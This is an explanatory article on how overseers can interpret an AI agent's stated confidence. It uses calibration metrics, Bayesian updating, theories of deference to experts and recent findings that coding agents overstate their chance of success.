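# How overseers should update on an AI system's own stated confidence

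## What a stated confidence is and how its quality is measured

A stated confidence is an AI model's own report, in numbers or words, of how likely its answer, forecast or finished task is to be correct. Researchers also call it verbalized confidence. The overseer is the person, team or institution that must decide whether to rely on the model's work. An overseer can get a stated confidence just by asking the model, but deciding how far to believe it takes more effort.

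Suppose a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own, submits a patch for a software bug and reports that it is 80% sure the patch works. Similar patches from the same agent have worked 35% of the time. Should the overseer believe 80%, 35% or something else? *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on 100 repair tasks from real software projects. In the study, models reviewed patches written by agents built on the same models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex gave the patches an average 73% chance of success, and 35% succeeded.

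An overseer can defer to the agent by adopting its stated 80% as their own probability. Or they can treat the report as evidence and apply Bayes' rule to it, which the literature on expert opinion calls supra-Bayesian updating. Either way, the overseer needs to know what kind of number the 80% is and how accurate the agent's earlier numbers were.

The problem of scoring stated confidence is older than language models. Glenn Brier published a formula for scoring weather forecasters' probabilities in 1950, and statisticians such as Leonard Savage, writing in 1971, worked out how to elicit honest probabilities from experts. Researchers took up the problem for language models around 2022, when *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* presented a version of GPT-3 trained to state reasonably calibrated probabilities for its answers to elementary mathematics problems.

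### Stated confidence, token probability and sample agreement

Two other signals are often called "confidence" too, so an overseer reading a published result should check which signal the researchers measured.

One is token probability. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) and then picking one. The probability of a whole answer y to a question x is the product over its T tokens:

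p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean, which is the T-th root of the product for an answer of T tokens. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.71. If an agent writes a 1,000-token patch with a probability of 0.99 for each token, the product is about 0.00004 and the geometric mean is 0.99. Both figures measure how predictable the text was, but the overseer wants to know whether the patch fixes the bug, which neither figure measures.

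Even for short answers, token probability depends on the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer constant and measured its token probability after different prompts, using five open models and four sets of questions. The geometric mean token probability averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt under which the model had originally produced the answer. Changing the prompt also changed how the answers ranked by token probability, and in 8 of the 20 pairings of model and question set it reversed whether token probability or stated confidence was better calibrated.

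The other signal is sample agreement, which is how often the model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times. If four runs in five give the same answer, agreement is 80%. Free-text answers must first be grouped by meaning, and many of the methods compared in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) use a separate model to judge whether one answer implies or contradicts another. Patches are even harder to group, since two of them can differ in every line and both fix the bug. High agreement also doesn't show that an answer is correct, because a model with a firm misconception can repeat the same wrong answer in every run.

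Unlike both, stated confidence is part of the text that the model writes. It may be a number, or a hedge such as "I am not very sure" that someone has to convert into a number before scoring it. Good calibration in one signal does not guarantee good calibration in another. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated statements, or the reverse.

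Overseers of closed models, which companies run on their own servers and offer through a programming interface, often have only the statement. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, listed what the main interfaces return. Anthropic's Claude models have never supplied token probabilities. Google's Gemini stopped supplying them with version 3.0 Pro in November 2025. OpenAI cut the number of alternative tokens it shows from 20 in GPT-4.1 to 5 in GPT-5.2, and only under some configurations. Access has since narrowed further: OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists the request for token probabilities among the parameters that developers must omit, and Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes the matching field in Claude's replies as always empty. (With a model whose weights are open to download, the overseer can still read the probabilities directly.)

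Overseers can still sample repeatedly, but Anthropic's compatibility interface returns one answer per request, so five samples take five requests. If an agent works through T steps and N samples are drawn at each step, cost and delay grow on the order of N × T. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) judges this rarely acceptable for interactive agents. Asking the agent to state its confidence as a number adds only a line of text to its existing output.

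### Credence, base rate, odds and likelihood ratio

A credence is the probability that someone actually assigns to a claim. An overseer with a credence of 0.6 that a patch works would consider it fair to risk $3 to win $2 by betting that it does. The base rate is the share of similar past cases in which the system was right, regardless of what it reports about the present case. If 35 of the last 100 similar patches worked, the base rate is 0.35.

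A base rate depends on both the system and the type of task. On the same 100 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues measured success rates of 35% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, so one agent's record is a poor substitute for another's. An agent that succeeds on 35% of all repairs may succeed on far more of the one-line ones, so its base rate for a new patch depends on which past patches count as "similar", and there is no neutral way to decide that.

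The odds for a probability p are p/(1 − p). A probability of 35% gives odds of 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54, and a probability of 80% gives odds of 0.80/0.20, or 4. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is −0.62 in the first case, 1.39 in the second, and 0 for a probability of 50%.

The likelihood ratio of a report is its probability when the system is right divided by its probability when the system is wrong. If the agent reports 80% confidence on 60% of its working patches and on 30% of its failing ones, the ratio is 2. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, so independent pieces of evidence add when odds are expressed as logarithms. A ratio of 2 adds 0.69 to the natural log odds, and a second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength adds another 0.69. If the agent reported 80% equally often on working and failing patches, the ratio would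 be 1 and the report would not change the odds.

### Calibration and discrimination

A system is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 80% of the claims to which it gives 80% confidence are true. In symbols, P(right | report = q) = q for every value q that the system uses. Calibration is a property of a run of cases. If an agent reports 80% confidence in each of its patches, one failed patch is no evidence of bad calibration, but 65 failures in 100 patches are strong evidence.

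Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. An agent discriminates well if it states higher confidence for patches that work than for patches that fail, even if its confidence is far too high for all of them.

A system can have either property without the other. In the table below, three invented agents report on the same ten patches, four of which work.

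| Patch | Outcome | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | works | 40% | 95% | 60% |
| 2 | works | 40% | 95% | 60% |
| 3 | works | 40% | 95% | 60% |
| 4 | works | 40% | 95% | 20% |
| 5 | fails | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| 6 | fails | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| 7 | fails | 40% | 80% | 20% |
| 8 | fails | 40% | 80% | 20% |
| 9 | fails | 40% | 80% | 20% |
| 10 | fails | 40% | 80% | 20% |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, since it gives every patch 40% and 40% of them work, but its ratings don't help an overseer choose which patch to inspect. Agent B separates the working patches from the failing ones perfectly, but it is badly calibrated. None of the six patches it rated at 80% works, and an overseer who took its reports at face value would expect eight or nine successes in ten. Agent C is calibrated (three of the five patches it rated at 60% work, as does one of the five it rated at 20%)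 and discriminates moderately well.

An overseer can repair agent B's defect more easily than agent A's. With a long enough record, the overseer learns that 95% from agent B means "works" and 80% means "fails", and can relabel the reports. Agent A gives every patch the same number, so relabelling it won't show which patch is bad.

### Three scores and what each misses

Every common measure needs, for each case, the report pᵢ and a label yᵢ that is 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong. The label deserves as much care as the report. A patch can pass a project's tests and still fail its users, so before asking how confident the system is that a patch works, the overseer should decide whether "works" means passing the tests or meeting the users' needs. Where no simple check exists, researchers often have another model grade the answers, as Wang and Zhang did with GPT-5.1 for open-ended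 questions, and the grader's mistakes then affect the measured calibration.

**Brier score.** This is the mean squared distance between report and outcome, over N cases:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. A forecaster who has a credence of q and reports p expects a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right disappears only when p = q, so reporting one's true credence gives the best expected score. Formulas with this property are called proper scoring rules. If 35% of the coding agent's patches work, reporting 80% on every patch scores 0.43 on average, which is worse than the 0.23 from reporting 35% on every patch. Always reporting the base rate is a more demanding benchmark than it sounds. On four-choice questions, a guesser who always reports 25% would score 0.1875 on average. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang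 and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen commercial models, and five did worse than that.

The Brier score reflects calibration and discrimination at once. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, building on work by the meteorologist Allan Murphy in 1973, split it into parts:

Brier = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration is how much the score would fall if we replaced each report with the actual success rate among the cases that received it. Discrimination is how much lower those corrected reports score than a constant report of the base rate. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, which no forecaster can influence.

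The Brier score doesn't account for the overseer's own threshold. It gives equal weight to every possible cut-off between accepting and rejecting, but an overseer usually has only one. Agent B has the worst Brier score of the three, but an overseer who merges only patches rated above 90% would do best with agent B, because they would merge the four patches that work and no others.

**Expected calibration error (ECE).** Sort the reports into bins, commonly ten of equal width, and average the gaps between what the system reported and what happened:

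ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) × |share right in bin b − mean report in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b. The result depends on the choice of bins, since agent B scores 0.50 if its two values fall into separate bins and 0.46 if they share one. The formula also hides the direction of the error because it takes absolute values. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports overconfidence separately, as the mean stated confidence minus the share of correct answers (+0.46 for agent B). More seriously, ECE does not measure discrimination, so agent A gets a perfect 0.

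**AUROC.** The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the cut-off moves. The area has a simpler reading:

AUROC = P(report on a random right answer > report on a random wrong answer)

AUROC is the share of comparisons between a working patch and a failing one in which the working patch has the higher report, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Agent C's reports allow 4 × 6 = 24 such comparisons. The working patch has the higher report in 12 of them and the same report in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. AUROC does not measure how high or low the reports are, because it depends only on their order.

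| | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Agent B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.385 | 0.385 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Agent C | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration measures because it does not show whether the confidence numbers themselves are meaningful. That seems right for a user who uses a model once and has to take a stated 80% at face value. But an overseer who keeps a record of outcomes may find a high AUROC more useful than a low ECE, since they can use the record to calibrate the model's stated confidence.

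All three scores require a long record, which is a practical difficulty. Ten patches keep the arithmetic short but are too few to assess a real agent, and even 100 leave a wide margin of error. For the GPT-5.2-Codex reviews, Kaddour and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.70. The reports might therefore separate good patches from bad ones moderately well, or no better than chance.

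## Whether to adopt the number or treat it as evidence

Statisticians and philosophers have debated since the 1970s whether to adopt an expert's stated probability or treat it as evidence, mostly with weather forecasters, physicians and other human experts in mind. The two approaches can agree, because under certain conditions updating on the stated probability by Bayes' rule means adopting it. When the coding agent reports 80% confidence in a patch and similar patches have worked 35% of the time, the overseer has to judge whether those conditions hold.

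### What deference commits the overseer to

Haim Gaifman, a logician, defined an expert in 1988 as someone whose probability you would adopt merely on learning what it is. Adam Elga and other philosophers later took up the idea, according to Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*. In symbols, the overseer defers to the agent if

P(right | report = q) = q, for every q

Here P is the overseer's probability before reading the report. The equation applies to every number the agent might give, so an overseer who would accept a report of 60% but not one of 99% is not deferring in this sense.

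The equation also constrains what the overseer may believe beforehand. Averaging both sides over the possible reports gives

P(right) = Σ P(report = q) × q

The left side is the overseer's current credence, and the right side is the average report they expect. An overseer who plans to defer must therefore expect the agent's reports to average out to their current credence. Anyone who expects GPT-5.2-Codex to behave as it did in the tests by Kaddour and colleagues has a credence of 35% but expects an average report of 73%, so they can know before the agent reports anything that they cannot coherently plan to adopt whatever number it gives.

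The statistician Morris DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, named two beliefs that would justify deferring to an expert. You must believe that the expert has all your relevant information, and perhaps more, and that the expert processes it as you would if you had the information and the training. DeGroot applied this to both human experts and expert systems, the programs that then dominated artificial intelligence. By his standard, you have built an expert system for yourself only if you would accept its prediction in every case it might handle.

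Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995), in *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions*, prove that a version of these beliefs is enough to justify adopting the expert's number. Suppose you and the expert start with the same information and prior, and the expert then learns something more, X, and reports P(right | X). You don't see X, but you know that any X that could have led the expert to report 80% would have led you to 80% as well. Learning only that the expert reported 80% should therefore also lead you to 80%.

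The proof also works in reverse, so if you are disposed to adopt someone's reports, your probabilities are the same as if that person had started from your prior and then learned more. Deferring to the coding agent therefore means treating it as a better-informed version of yourself. That is hard to reconcile with its record, in which its stated confidence is far above its success rate.

### Treating the report as an observation

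The alternative developed in decision analysis. Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, presented what he called the first theory of consulting experts wholly consistent with subjective probability. In this theory, decision makers first encode what they know about the expert, then use Bayesian inference to incorporate the expert's opinion into their own. Roussos traces the name "supra-Bayesian" to a 1976 book by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa.

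*On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) compares the decision maker to a surveyor, whose readings of angles and distances rarely fit together exactly. The surveyor treats the readings as fallible measurements and uses geometry to estimate the true positions. In the paper's external approach, an investigator likewise treats someone's stated probabilities as data for updating the investigator's own. The stated probabilities need not be consistent with one another, as long as the investigator's are. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) provides a taxonomy of the solutions proposed by then and an annotated bibliography.

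The update itself takes three lines. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the patch is right, and the probability that it is wrong, after a report of q:

P(right | q) = P(q | right) × P(right) / P(q)

P(wrong | q) = P(q | wrong) × P(wrong) / P(q)

Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(q), which is the same in both:

P(right | q) / P(wrong | q) = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [P(q | right) / P(q | wrong)]

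The posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio of the report. The calculation uses the reported number q only to identify which report the overseer received, so the update would work equally well if the agent reported colours instead of numbers.

Suppose that the agent reported 80% or more on 60% of its past successes and on 48% of its past failures. The likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.48, or 1.25. The prior odds of 0.54 become 0.67, which is a probability of about 40%. Counts from 1,000 past patches show the same thing:

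| | Worked | Failed | Total | Share that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report of 80% or more | 210 | 312 | 522 | 40% |
| Report below 80% | 140 | 338 | 478 | 29% |
| All patches | 350 | 650 | 1,000 | 35% |

A high report raises the overseer's credence by five percentage points, and a lower one reduces it by six. A credence of 80% after a high report would be correct only if the likelihood ratio were about 7.4. The agent would then have given high reports on only about 52 of its 650 failures, but it gave them on 312.

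The correction can also go upwards. Lindley and colleagues worked through a model in which the expert's reported log odds follow a bell curve, with mean m₁ when the claim is true, mean m₀ when it is false, and the same variance v in both cases. Write L for the reported log odds. Bayes' rule then gives

posterior log odds = prior log odds + [(m₁ − m₀)/v] × [L − (m₁ + m₀)/2]

In the example, the prior is 50%, the means are 1 and −1, and the variance is 1.25. The fraction (m₁ − m₀)/v is then 1.6, so a report of 67% should raise the investigator's probability to 75%, because this expert's reports are closer to 50% than the information they carry justifies.

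An overconfident agent with poor discrimination produces the opposite result. In an invented example, the agent's reports have mean log odds of 1.2 for working patches and 0.9 for failing ones, with a variance of 1. Their AUROC is 0.58, the figure Kaddour and colleagues found for GPT-5.2-Codex. The multiplier is 0.3 and the midpoint is 1.05. A report of 80% has log odds of 1.39, only slightly above the midpoint, so it raises the overseer's probability that the patch works from 35% to just 37%.

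### When the two responses agree

Deference and Bayesian updating give the same answer when the posterior odds equal the reported odds. Writing r for the overseer's prior probability, this requires

P(q | right) / P(q | wrong) = [q/(1 − q)] ÷ [r/(1 − r)]

For an overseer to adopt the agent's number q by Bayesian updating, the report's likelihood ratio must be exactly the one that moves the overseer from r to q. If this holds for every q the agent uses, then P(right | report = q) = q, and the overseer regards the agent as calibrated for this kind of case. Deference is therefore Bayesian updating with this particular set of likelihoods. In the model by Lindley and colleagues, it requires a multiplier of 1 and prior log odds equal to the midpoint between the two means. The invented coding agent meets neither condition, since its multiplier is 0.3 and the midpoint is 1.05, while the overseer's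 prior log odds are −0.62.

Dawid and colleagues distinguish two kinds of calibration. Probability calibration, Lindley's term, is agreement between a single report and the overseer's own opinion on hearing it, so an overseer who adopts the agent's number treats the agent as calibrated in this sense. Frequency calibration is long-run agreement between a series of reports and the outcomes. A good record is the usual reason to adopt a report, but an overseer could defer to a new agent that has no record, or distrust a well-calibrated one because the present task is unlike the earlier ones. French (1986), in *Calibration and the Expert Problem*, suggests that calibration cannot usefully be defined independently of the decision maker.

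That may sound like a quibble, but an overseer can go wrong by applying a rule for "calibrated" experts without checking what the word means in it. Morris (1977), in *Combining Expert Judgments*, proved for a continuous quantity that a decision maker should multiply a calibrated expert's probabilities by their own and rescale the result to sum to one. If we carry the recipe over to a yes-or-no claim, a prior of 35% and a report of 80% give

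(0.35 × 0.80) / (0.35 × 0.80 + 0.65 × 0.20) = 68%

An overseer who defers to the agent would adopt its 80%. Multiplying the agent's odds by the overseer's is correct if the agent started from even odds and its evidence is independent of the evidence behind the overseer's 35%. But if the 35% is the agent's own success rate, and 80% of its patches with this report have worked, the agent's number already reflects the base rate. Multiplying would count the base rate twice, so the overseer should adopt 80%.

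If the record shows that the agent is miscalibrated, its reports may still be useful. Lindley and colleagues describe a meteorologist whose forecasts of 2/3 come true half the time, and recommend treating a 2/3 from this person as 1/2. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considers a forecaster whose 30% forecasts have come true 20% of the time, and suggests that the user might best assume 20%. Both are Bayesian updates with likelihoods taken from the record.

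Even a calibrated agent does not deserve deference if the overseer has further evidence that bears on the claim once the report is known. If E is everything else the overseer knows about the patch, they may ignore it only if

P(right | report = q, E) = P(right | report = q)

Suppose the overseer has run the patch against a private set of tests and one test failed. Perhaps 80% of all patches that the agent reports with this confidence work, but far fewer of those that fail a private test do, so the overseer should end up below 80%. Dawid and colleagues recommend that people in this position regard themselves as a second expert and combine the two opinions. Suppose instead that the overseer's evidence is the result of the project's public tests, which the agent saw and weighed properly before it reported. The report already includes that evidence, so an overseer who adjusted for it again would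 overcorrect.

Calibration on average is not enough reason to adopt an agent's stated confidence. An agent might be right on 80% of all the repairs to which it gives 80% confidence, but on only half of those that change a database. An overseer who knows that the current patch changes a database should not adopt the 80%.

When an overseer has evidence that an expert system lacks, DeGroot suggests telling the system everything relevant. With a language model, this can be as simple as pasting the failed test into the prompt and asking again. The new number then reflects both sets of evidence, at least in principle. The overseer still needs some reason to think that the model's reports are calibrated when it has this sort of evidence, and a track record collected without such evidence does not provide one.

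### The cost of a full prior

To do supra-Bayesian updating, a person needs a probability for every number the agent might report, both when the agent is right and when it is wrong, for every kind of claim it might make. With several agents, they also need to know how the reports depend on each other. A common complaint is that no one has such a prior. Even statisticians who favour the method concede part of this. In the lecture slides *Introduction to Expert Judgement*, French marks the probability of the experts' judgements given the truth as the term that is hard to define, because the judgements correlate with each other and with the decision maker's own.

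Roussos considers the Bayesian reply that a rational person might arrive at the right credence without calculating it, just as someone can catch a ball without doing trigonometry. Roussos accepts this as a defence of Bayesianism as a theory of what rational people do, but not as advice. Policymakers who consult scientists need a procedure they can follow, and so does an overseer who must write down how a team should treat an agent's reports.

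Roussos also objects that the method gives too much weight to the listener's prior opinion. If a weather app gives a 30% chance of a hurricane in London, why should your answer depend on your own uninformed guess about hurricanes? And why should the 30% matter only through your prior probability of hearing it, when it is itself a probability that your credence ought to be close to? These objections are good ones when the forecaster is excellent, but they are much weaker for the coding agent. The overseer's 35% is informed by the same agent's record on similar work, and the overseer has evidence that the agent's 80% is far from where their credence should be.

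Roussos raises a further objection, which applies to AI agents as much as to hurricanes. Experts often raise possibilities that the listener has never considered and so has no prior for. Suppose the overseer had thought only about whether the patch would work (35%) or fail harmlessly (65%), and the agent reports a 10% chance that the patch will delete users' data. The overseer has no earlier credence in that outcome to update.

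In place of supra-Bayesian updating, Roussos proposes to treat the report as a constraint. The listener sets their credence in the claim to the reported value and then adjusts everything that depends on it by a rule due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. If the overseer adopts 80% for the patch, their credence that the release will be on time becomes

Q(on time) = P(on time | works) × 0.80 + P(on time | fails) × 0.20

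With conditional probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the result is 78%. The calculation doesn't require a prior over possible reports. For an unfamiliar possibility, Roussos first adds it to the set of outcomes, keeping the probabilities of the old outcomes in the same proportions. An overseer who accepts the 10% chance of deleted data would then assign 31.5% to "works" and 58.5% to "fails harmlessly".

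The proposal is much easier to apply, but it assumes that the expert is worth deferring to. Roussos says explicitly that it is for real people who consult nearly ideal experts, and accepts that information about the source becomes crucial when the listener has to assess the expert and the claim at once. Overseers of AI agents usually have to assess both. Roussos also defends deferring to imperfect experts, arguing that because we don't know in which way they are wrong, we can still expect to do better by deferring than by keeping our prior. But an overseer who has a record of the coding agent does know in which way it is wrong, since its reports run too high.

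The second step of the proposal remains useful however the overseer arrives at their credence. If they replace the agent's number with 40% in the equation for the release, they get 54%.

### Two experts and the case against averaging

An overseer cannot simply defer when two experts disagree, because they cannot adopt both numbers. If the overseer defers to each expert in turn, they end up with the last number reported. An obvious fix is to average the reports, which also requires no prior over them.

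An example from DeGroot shows how badly averaging can fail. Two experts only ever report 25% or 75%. Out of 16 cases, both report 25% in one, both report 75% in nine, and they differ in the other six. The claim is true whenever they agree and false whenever they differ. Each expert is perfectly calibrated, since one of the four claims they rate at 25% is true, as are nine of the twelve they rate at 75%. Someone who hears only one expert should therefore defer to that expert, but someone who hears both knows the answer for certain. When both report 25%, the claim is true, even though the average of their reports is 25%.

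The example is artificial, but averaging also fails in general. Dawid and colleagues show that if you would adopt each expert's probability after hearing that expert alone, then averaging their reports with fixed positive weights is incoherent. For example, suppose one expert has discovered that the patch fails and reports 0%. You should go to 0% whatever the other expert reports, but the average stays above 0% unless the other expert also reports 0%.

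*Mixing Expert Opinion* (Weatherson, 2021) goes further, arguing that anyone who replaces supra-Bayesian updating with a pooling rule such as an average must give up Bayesian updating altogether, even for evidence unrelated to testimony. In its example, an urn holds 25 white and 25 black marbles, and someone secretly marks one. Ivy and Zack each estimate the probability that the marked marble is white. Ivy sees a jar that contains the marked marble and nine others drawn at random, counts seven white marbles among the ten, and reports 70%. The organiser then swaps the nine unmarked marbles for a fresh random draw. Zack sees the new jar and also reports 70%.

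A listener who knows the set-up can work out from the two reports that each jar held seven white marbles. The ordinary Bayesian update on that fact gives

(0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 84%

Both the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of the two experts' 70% reports would leave the listener at 70%. To insist on that answer, the listener would have to deny that Bayes' rule is the right way to learn from the contents of two jars. If the prior is not 50%, the listener should, by the same reasoning, multiply the two experts' odds and divide by the prior odds.

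Weatherson then changes how the experts' evidence is related. If the organiser swaps only some of the nine marbles, Ivy and Zack share part of their evidence and the exact answer has no neat formula. A mixture comes close to it in his calculations:

(1 − k) × (geometric mean of the reports) + k × (answer for independent evidence)

Here k is the listener's estimate of how independent the evidence is, from 0 to 1. If half the evidence is independent, the listener should be about 77% confident after two reports of 70%. The formula is almost as easy to use as an average, which weakens the case for pooling as a shortcut.

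In another variation, one expert sees twenty marbles and the other sees ten of the same twenty, and the listener doesn't know who saw more. The listener should then roughly adopt whichever report is further from the prior. Reports of 60% and 80%, for example, should leave the listener at 79.7%. Weatherson's explanation is that rational experts with stronger views probably have stronger evidence.

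This explanation is the part least likely to carry over to language models. If an agent habitually reports 80% on patches that mostly fail, its strong view is poor evidence that it knows something. All three cases also assume a listener who would defer to either expert alone, so an overseer would have to correct each model's report for that model's record before using any of these formulas. Weatherson acknowledges that the number of relationships a listener must specify roughly doubles with each added expert, and he leaves open how to respond to experts who know each other's opinions and still disagree.

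### What a limited overseer can keep

No overseer will write down a complete prior over an agent's reports. Statisticians have been looking for workable simplifications for decades, and *A Bayesian method for calibration and aggregation of expert judgement*, by Hartley and French, describes recent models that group experts, calibrate them and then aggregate their judgements. An overseer with one agent and a modest record of its past reports can use a much simpler model.

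The patch calculation used the base rate, the share of past successes with a high report, and the share of past failures with one. Even rough values for these can be enough to make a decision. If the overseer isn't sure whether high reports accompany 40% or 60% of failures, the likelihood ratio is between 1 and 1.5, and the probability of success is between 35% and 45%. Even a ratio of 3 would raise that probability only to 62%. An overseer who merges patches at 75% therefore doesn't need a precise ratio to know that this one needs more checking.

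An even simpler rule starts from the agent's average report. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, found that a weighted average of the decision maker's prior and the experts' reports can result from Bayes' theorem when the decision maker has specified only the mean of the reports, given a further consistency condition. For a single agent, any rule that is linear in the report and leaves the overseer's average credence at the base rate must have the form

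credence = base rate + w × (report − agent's average report)

The weight w depends on how well the reports have tracked outcomes. With a base rate of 35%, an average report of 73% and a weight of 0.2, a report of 80% gives an estimate of 36%. The report barely moves the estimate from the base rate because 80% is close to this agent's average. If the average report equals the base rate and w is 1, the estimate equals the report, which is deference. The formula is an approximation, and a large weight can produce impossible values below 0 or above 1.

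It also helps to write down the base rate before reading the report. An overseer who sees the 80% first may find reasons to count only the agent's more successful patches as "similar". The 80% would then influence both the prior and the update.

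## How to ask for the number, and what current models answer

After writing down a base rate, an overseer can ask the agent for its number. The overseer has to decide what event the probability refers to, when to ask, which model to ask, whether to request a verdict on the work or a search for its faults, and what scale the answer should use. Some of these choices can change the number by more than it differs between a working patch and a failing one.

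The idea of asking a model how confident it is comes from studies of models that are now obsolete. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) showed that models could partly predict which questions they would answer correctly. Lin, Hilton and Evans published *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* the same year. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that chat models' stated probabilities were better calibrated than their token probabilities, but *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2024) found that the stated probabilities still tended to be too high.

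### An answer or a whole task

Kadavath and colleagues asked models for the probability that they knew an answer. Kaddour and colleagues adapted the question to agents:

P(success) = P(an agent built on model M completes task t | I)

Here I is whatever information the model has when it replies, such as the task description, a half-finished run or a complete patch. Whether a model knows the capital of France depends only on what it has already learned, but whether it can fix a bug depends on a long series of edits, commands and test runs, none of which has happened yet if the overseer asks at the start.

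A question about a whole task also needs a clear definition of success. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving in one or two focused sessions. The model then worked on them for almost three weeks, with web search and parallel copies of itself, so the results reflect more effort than the request described. Two of its answers were correct only because the problem's wording omitted a condition, and the researchers removed both problems from their main analysis.

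An overseer who asks a coding agent for its confidence should include in the question a definition of a working patch and a limit on the time or money the agent may spend.

### Before, during or after the work

Kaddour and colleagues compared estimates made before, during and after the work. They drew their 100 repairs at random from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, where a repair changes an average of 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and other agents built on the same models estimated the chance of success. Before the work, the estimating agent saw the bug description and could read the existing code. During the work, it saw the run so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch applied to the code. It never had access to the test results.

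| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean stated confidence before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean stated confidence after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean stated confidence after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

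All three models were far too confident, whether or not they had seen a patch. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%.

In this test, the agents judged slightly worse after the work than before it, even though they then had a patch to read. AUROC fell for all three models, but the difference may be chance. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it. The three models attempted the same 100 tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across three separate experiments would be.

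Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a finished patch leads an agent to focus more on how plausible the patch looks and less on how hard the task is. One task was to add support for a new dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. An agent asked beforehand gave a 45% chance of success, because the fix depended on an exact name inside another program that it had no reference for. The patch failed, but an agent that read it gave 82% and thought the logic seemed sound.

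An overseer can also ask at both times and combine the numbers. Keeping the lower number reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32, compared with asking only afterwards. Keeping the higher one raised its AUROC from 0.58 to 0.68 but inflated its stated confidence further. Both results come from 100 tasks, which is too few to base a rule on.

The models' mid-task estimates fell as the work went on. Claude's averaged 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at halfway and 17% at three quarters, which was below its true success rate. Over the same stretch, GPT-5.2-Codex's fell from 67% to 47% and Gemini's from 87% to 67%. When a new agent built on Claude read the finished patches, its estimates averaged 61%.

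Confidence fell in successful and failed runs alike, so an overseer who stopped a run because of a drop might stop one that would have succeeded. Confidence declined in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's, and the averages for successful and failed runs stayed within five points of each other. Claude's confidence fell further in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). Only Gemini's estimates became more informative during the run, with AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64, and that result rests on just 22 successes.

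Some researchers ask agents for their confidence at every step. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on household tasks in a text simulation, text adventure games and a simulated online shop. With each action, the agent gave a number from 0 to 100 for the chance that the whole attempt would succeed. Hathidara preferred this to asking whether the current step was correct, because several actions can be reasonable at the same point.

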